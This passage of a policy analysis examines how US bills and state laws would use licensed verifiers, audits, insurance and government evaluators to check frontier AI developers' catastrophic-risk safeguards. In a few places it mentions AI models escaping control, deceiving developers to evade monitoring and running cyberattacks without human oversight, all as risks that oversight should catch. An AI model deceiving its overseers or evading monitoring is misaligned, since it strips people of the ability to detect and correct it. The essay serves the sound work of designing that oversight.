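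An AI overseer would also need inspectors, and would have to recruit them from the same few hundred people. Even the PCAOB and the SEC, which oversee a far larger profession, hired new enforcement leaders from law firms and an accounting firm in 2026. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post recommends that Congress ask whether regulators who came from the Big Four stayed out of decisions about their former employers. An AI overseer should routinely publish its staff's recusals from such decisions.

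The PCAOB's recent history shows the risk of giving one body too much power. A government that wanted less critical AI audits could replace the overseer's board or cut its budget, and auditors would soon notice. Fixed terms for board members offer some protection, although the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling limits how far Congress can shield them from dismissal. Publishing each draft finding that the board changes, with its reasons, would be a more dependable safeguard. Even if the overseer withheld the audited company's secrets, outsiders could see whether its inspectors had become more lenient or its board had overruled them.

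## Licensed verifiers in US bills and state laws

Lawmakers in Congress and several states have considered letting government-approved private bodies judge whether AI developers manage their risks well enough. These bodies are usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The government decides what result it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and IVOs compete to check for it using their own methods.

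AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of current IVO proposals, traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to safety standards. Dean Ball argued for a version he calls "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

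Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance can't keep up with the technology. They say independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work closer to the technology, and that competition would push them to improve their tests. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, calls for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

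Unlike auditors under New York City's hiring law, an IVO would design its own tests. The government would have to approve those tests, whereas the definitions that platforms supply for their EU audits don't need government approval.

### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the most detailed attempt to write this approach into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its auditing duties depend on the company's size.

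| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | A yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

In the compliance audit, a third party checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework. The developer writes the framework and chooses its risk thresholds. If the framework treats a model as dangerous once it completes 80% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and the developer releases a model that completes 75%, the auditor can accurately report that the developer followed its framework without judging whether 80% was a sensible limit. Facebook's auditor was in the same position when it checked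 the company against a threshold of seven infringements.

The bill would limit the developer's freedom to write a lax framework by giving a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. How much this helps depends on whether the Under Secretary sets actual limits or only lists the topics a framework has to cover.

An IVO would have the broader job of judging whether a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. Congress would set the standard, so a developer couldn't pass just by following its own rules. It would have to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

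### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

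The IVO has to consider both the probability and the size of the benefits and risks. The simplest way is to compare expected values. If a model's expected benefits are worth *B*, and it has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that costs *H*, the developer meets the standard when *B* > *pH*, which is the same as *p* being below *B*/*H*.

Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and the catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The highest acceptable probability is then 4%. Three IVOs, each using methods the government has approved, might reach these results:

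| IVO | Estimated probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $5 billion | Adequate |
| B | 3% | $15 billion | Adequate |
| C | 6% | $30 billion | Inadequate |

METR found it hard to settle on a figure for Anthropic's rate of progress, so estimates this far apart are quite possible. A developer assigned one of the three IVOs at random would have a one-in-three chance of getting C, the critical one, but a developer that chooses its IVO can avoid C if it knows how strict each one is.

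The standard also allows more risk as a model becomes more useful. If the developer persuades the IVO that the benefits are worth $100 billion, the acceptable probability of a $500 billion catastrophe rises to 20%. Much of the benefit would go to the company and its customers, while other people could suffer most of the harm.

Another weakness is that the definition compares total benefits with total risk and ignores what an extra safeguard would cost. IVO B estimated the expected harm at $15 billion. A $10 million safeguard that halved the probability of harm would reduce the expected harm by $7.5 billion, but the definition doesn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The Under Secretary could correct this by writing minimum assessment requirements that make IVOs look for cheap safeguards the developer has left out.

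ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves developers to do the cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a dangerous model. The IVO would review that analysis, which partly answers the objection, but it wouldn't approve each model before release. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Disobeying the suspension would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. For less urgent faults, the IVO would recommend corrections, and later regulations would specify when a developer must make them.

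### Getting and losing a license

To get a license, an organization would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would have to describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods the organization will use, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them. It would also have to name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

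The applicant would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. Regulations would require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise the Under Secretary on whom to license.

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses have acceptable safeguards. No current method can ensure this, so an Under Secretary who took the test literally might license nobody. The duty to hire an IVO would then never start, because it begins at least a year after the first suitable IVO receives its license. If the government finished its rules on time and issued that license three months later, the first IVO report might not arrive until 27 months after the bill became law.

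The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified don't have acceptable safeguards.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other obligations, such as those on reporting.

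Under an exception to the rule about verified models, an IVO keeps its license if it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. This gives the IVO a reason to report problems even to a valued client. It could also encourage the IVO to protect itself with long lists of minor recommendations, although the IVO must also sign an opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate.

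Enforcing these rules would take a capable office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill doesn't authorize any funding or hiring for the Under Secretary. The bill lets the government charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Without more money, the office might struggle to read the plans it receives, let alone check whether IVOs follow them.

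### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The bill's clearest financial rules apply to the compliance audit, even though the IVO has the more important job.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | The federal standard, applied with methods the IVO proposed and the government approved |
| Approval of the auditor | None | Federal license |
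| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Payment that depends on the result | Prohibited | No rule in the bill |
| Financial interests | Neither side may have one in the other | Regulations would define conflicts of interest |
| First recipient of the report | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

The Under Secretary would probably prohibit result-based fees for IVOs as well, but Congress could easily settle the matter by copying the rule from the compliance audit section. Ordinary fees are a harder problem because an IVO that must be independent of the AI industry could still get most of its income from a few AI developers. The bill doesn't limit how long a developer can keep the same IVO or require the developer to get permission to replace it. It also doesn't stop one firm from doing both the compliance audit and the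 IVO assessment, or require a cooling-off period for staff. The regulations could add such rules.

The bill is much stronger on evidence and publication. Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the IVO would report any serious limits on its access. The government would receive the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't edit it first or suppress it by changing IVOs. METR had no such protection when it assessed Anthropic.

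The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It could remove material only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and would have to describe and justify what it removed. The Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed too broad, and so could see the most important evidence even if it was withheld from readers.

The IVO would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier finding. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a result. This could work like the surprise re-checks of pollution audits in Gujarat if a different IVO did the second assessment, which the bill allows but doesn't require.

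Licensed IVOs would have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. An IVO could be sued only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused the harm. It couldn't be sued for damages over careless work alone. Without some protection, few organizations would risk a claim of billions of dollars for a contract worth a few million. But a cap on damages would also have dealt with that risk, while leaving IVOs liable for negligence. The bill sets fines for developers that break its verification rules but none for IVOs, so an IVO's main risk would be losing its license.

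### The December version

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Trahan has since proposed a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision still relies on IVOs and would let a new Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. They call it the least prescriptive of three major AI bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Their summary doesn't mention any change to how developers choose and pay IVOs.

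The largest reported change is that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force. A state could, for example, require random assignment of auditors even if Congress didn't. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered, including outside audits of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The newsletter Policy Gradients supported the July bill and noted that it would generally preserve state authority over how people use AI. ARI complained that the restriction on states had no end date.

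The revision has less political support so far. Obernolte has not formally signed on, though Trahan says they are still talking. None of the three bills was law as of December 4, 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot

State proposals have mostly offered developers a legal advantage for using a verifier. Under California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, the state attorney general would have accredited private verifiers, and meeting a verifier's standards would have shielded a developer from tort lawsuits over harm it caused. The bill failed in 2026. That spring, Connecticut passed a broad AI law with a multi-year pilot program in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't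 protect it completely. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea.

| | Who approves the verifier | Who would usually choose and pay it | Legal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer | None for the developer, but broad immunity for the IVO |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | State attorney general | The developer | A shield from tort liability |
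| Connecticut's pilot | State consumer-protection department | The developer | Help in court, but not full protection |

A legal shield gives developers a good reason to volunteer for verification, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of owing $5 billion in damages, a complete shield saves it an expected $50 million a year. If certification only reduces the chance of losing in court by a quarter, the expected saving is $12.5 million a year. Both amounts could be far larger than the verifier's fee, so a developer that expected to fail an honest assessment could afford to pay generously for a lenient one.

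Connecticut's approach is safer because a court can still examine whether the certified company was careless, which gives people harmed by a product some protection against a bad certificate. Under SB 813, a verifier's mistake could have defeated their claim. The limit of five IVOs makes each one easier for the state to supervise, but it would also make the state more reluctant to remove one, and it limits competition, which supporters consider a main strength of the model.

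### Would the threat of losing a license work?

AI Frontiers mainly objects that IVOs would typically be paid by the companies they verify, which rewards leniency. Competition could make this worse, as it may have done when Fitch challenged the two dominant credit rating agencies. IVOs would have to use methods that meet the government's minimum, but they could still compete by interpreting the results generously.

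Fathom replies that the government can revoke a verifier's license when its work proves inadequate in practice. A verifier that pleased one client with a false report could therefore lose all its clients. Whether that risk deters a verifier depends on how many clients it has and how often the government catches false reports.

The incentive model from the pollution experiments gives a rough answer. Suppose an IVO has *n* clients, each worth the same amount in future fees. If it issues an honest but unfavorable report, it loses one client with probability *p*. If it issues a misleading report, it loses its license, and therefore all *n* clients, with probability *q*. Honesty pays better when *q* is greater than *p*/*n*, whatever the size of the fees.

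| Clients | Share of misleading reports the government must catch if *p* = 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50% |
| 2 | More than 25% |
| 4 | More than 12.5% |
| 6 | More than 8.3% |

An IVO with six clients has much more to lose than one that depends on a single developer, so the license is an advantage over the voluntary evaluations that developers arrange now. But this advantage depends on the government being willing to revoke the license of an IVO that assesses six of the world's largest AI developers, when few others could take over. The regulator might prefer to issue a warning. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on new clients, would be more credible.

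The government also can't identify lenient IVOs by waiting for disasters. If an IVO approves safeguards that leave a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there is still a 95% chance of five years without one. Under a stricter IVO whose approved safeguards leave a 0.1% chance each year, that figure is 99.5%, so five years without a catastrophe would do little to show which IVO was too lenient.

Under the July bill, the Under Secretary can revoke an IVO's license after finding that models it verified don't have acceptable safeguards, without waiting for a catastrophe. Evidence could come from repeat assessments or from the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report within 72 hours, such as stolen model weights or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. These incidents are likely to be more common than catastrophes, so a regulator that compared them with earlier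 IVO reports could spot missed problems sooner. The regulator would need technical staff for this, and inspections of financial auditors show that such work can improve audits.

Fathom is therefore right that the power to revoke licenses can discipline IVOs, but only if the government regularly repeats their work. Having the government assign an IVO to each developer would help more directly. The developer could still pay a fixed fee, and it could object to an IVO because of a conflict of interest but not because it considered the IVO too strict.

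### Insurance and the price of rare disasters

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Developers would have to buy cover for harm their models cause. An insurer that wrongly judged a model safe might have to pay the claim from its own capital, while an IVO would still collect its fee after the same mistake.

If an insurer promises to pay up to $10 billion for a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening each year, its expected claims are $100 million a year. An insurer that thinks the chance is 0.2% might charge little more than $20 million and lose about $80 million a year on average. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to find the true figure, and they could offer a lower premium to a developer that improved its safeguards.

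The true figure is hard to find because frontier AI has few developers and a short history, whereas car insurers can learn from millions of accidents. Suppose six developers operate for four years without a catastrophe. An insurer then has 24 developer-years of data, which is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any annual risk up to about 12% per developer. On a $10 billion policy, the expected claims could be $1 million a year (at a risk of 0.01%) or more than $1 billion (at 12%). Showing from experience alone that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 500 years with six developers, and the models would change long before then.

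Insurers cover some rare disasters by modeling their causes. For a hurricane, they can combine weather simulations with data on the strength of the buildings in its path. For AI, they would need to know how capable a model is, how well its safeguards resist attack and how likely it is to evade monitoring. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would investigate the same questions, so mandatory insurance wouldn't remove the need for evaluators. Insurers would hire them instead of developers, and an insurer with $10 billion at stake has more reason to want an honest evaluation than a developer waiting to release a product.

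Developers could still shop around. If five insurers made honest but uncertain estimates of the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate could offer the lowest price and would probably get the contract. That insurer is the most likely to have underestimated the risk. A careful insurer would add a margin for this, but a careless one could undercut it for years before a disaster exposed the mistake. Regulators would have to check that insurers held enough capital to pay claims and hadn't excluded the most dangerous events from their policies.

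Insurance also gives weak incentives for the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe costs $500 billion and the policy pays $10 billion, the insurer bears 2% of the cost. The insurer still has a reason to prevent the catastrophe, because any loss above $10 billion costs it the full $10 billion. But the premium reflects only that 2%, so the developer pays far less than the harm it risks causing. The insurer also gains nothing from a safeguard that reduces the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion. Private insurers could not fully cover the worst nuclear accidents either, so since 1957 the Price–Anderson Act has combined mandatory private insurance for US reactors with a limit on the industry's liability.

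Mandatory insurance would probably work best for harms of up to several billion dollars, such as a large cyberattack. These meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, and an insurer could survive paying for one. For larger disasters, the government would still need to decide how much risk is acceptable and have someone check it. The government could require both insurance and an IVO, and let the insurer or the regulator choose the IVO.

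### Government approval and government testers

Two other proposals in Congress would give the government a more direct role in safety decisions. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues compare both proposals with the revised FRONTIER Act.

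| Proposal | Who tests the models | Government's power over release |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | IVOs | Can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Must approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators, before internal or external use | Can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

Under required approval, the developer would no longer make the final decision, but the government would still rely on IVOs for evidence. An unfavorable IVO report could then delay a product worth billions of dollars, so the developer would have even more reason to want a lenient report. The MONITOR Act would need stricter rules than the July FRONTIER Act on who can choose and dismiss the IVO.

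The SAFE AI Act draft would avoid that conflict, because the evaluators would work for the government and test models against standards it sets. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Government evaluators would have a legal right of access, which METR's staff inside Anthropic don't have. But an administration could press them to approve a favored company's model, just as political pressure has affected the PCAOB. Publishing the evaluators' findings would make such interference easier to detect. Evaluators who spent months in the same office could also become too sympathetic to the developer, which auditors call a familiarity threat. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk.

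The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act took effect, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. The government could use the time to recruit evaluators, but IVOs, insurers and developers would want to hire the same few hundred specialists.
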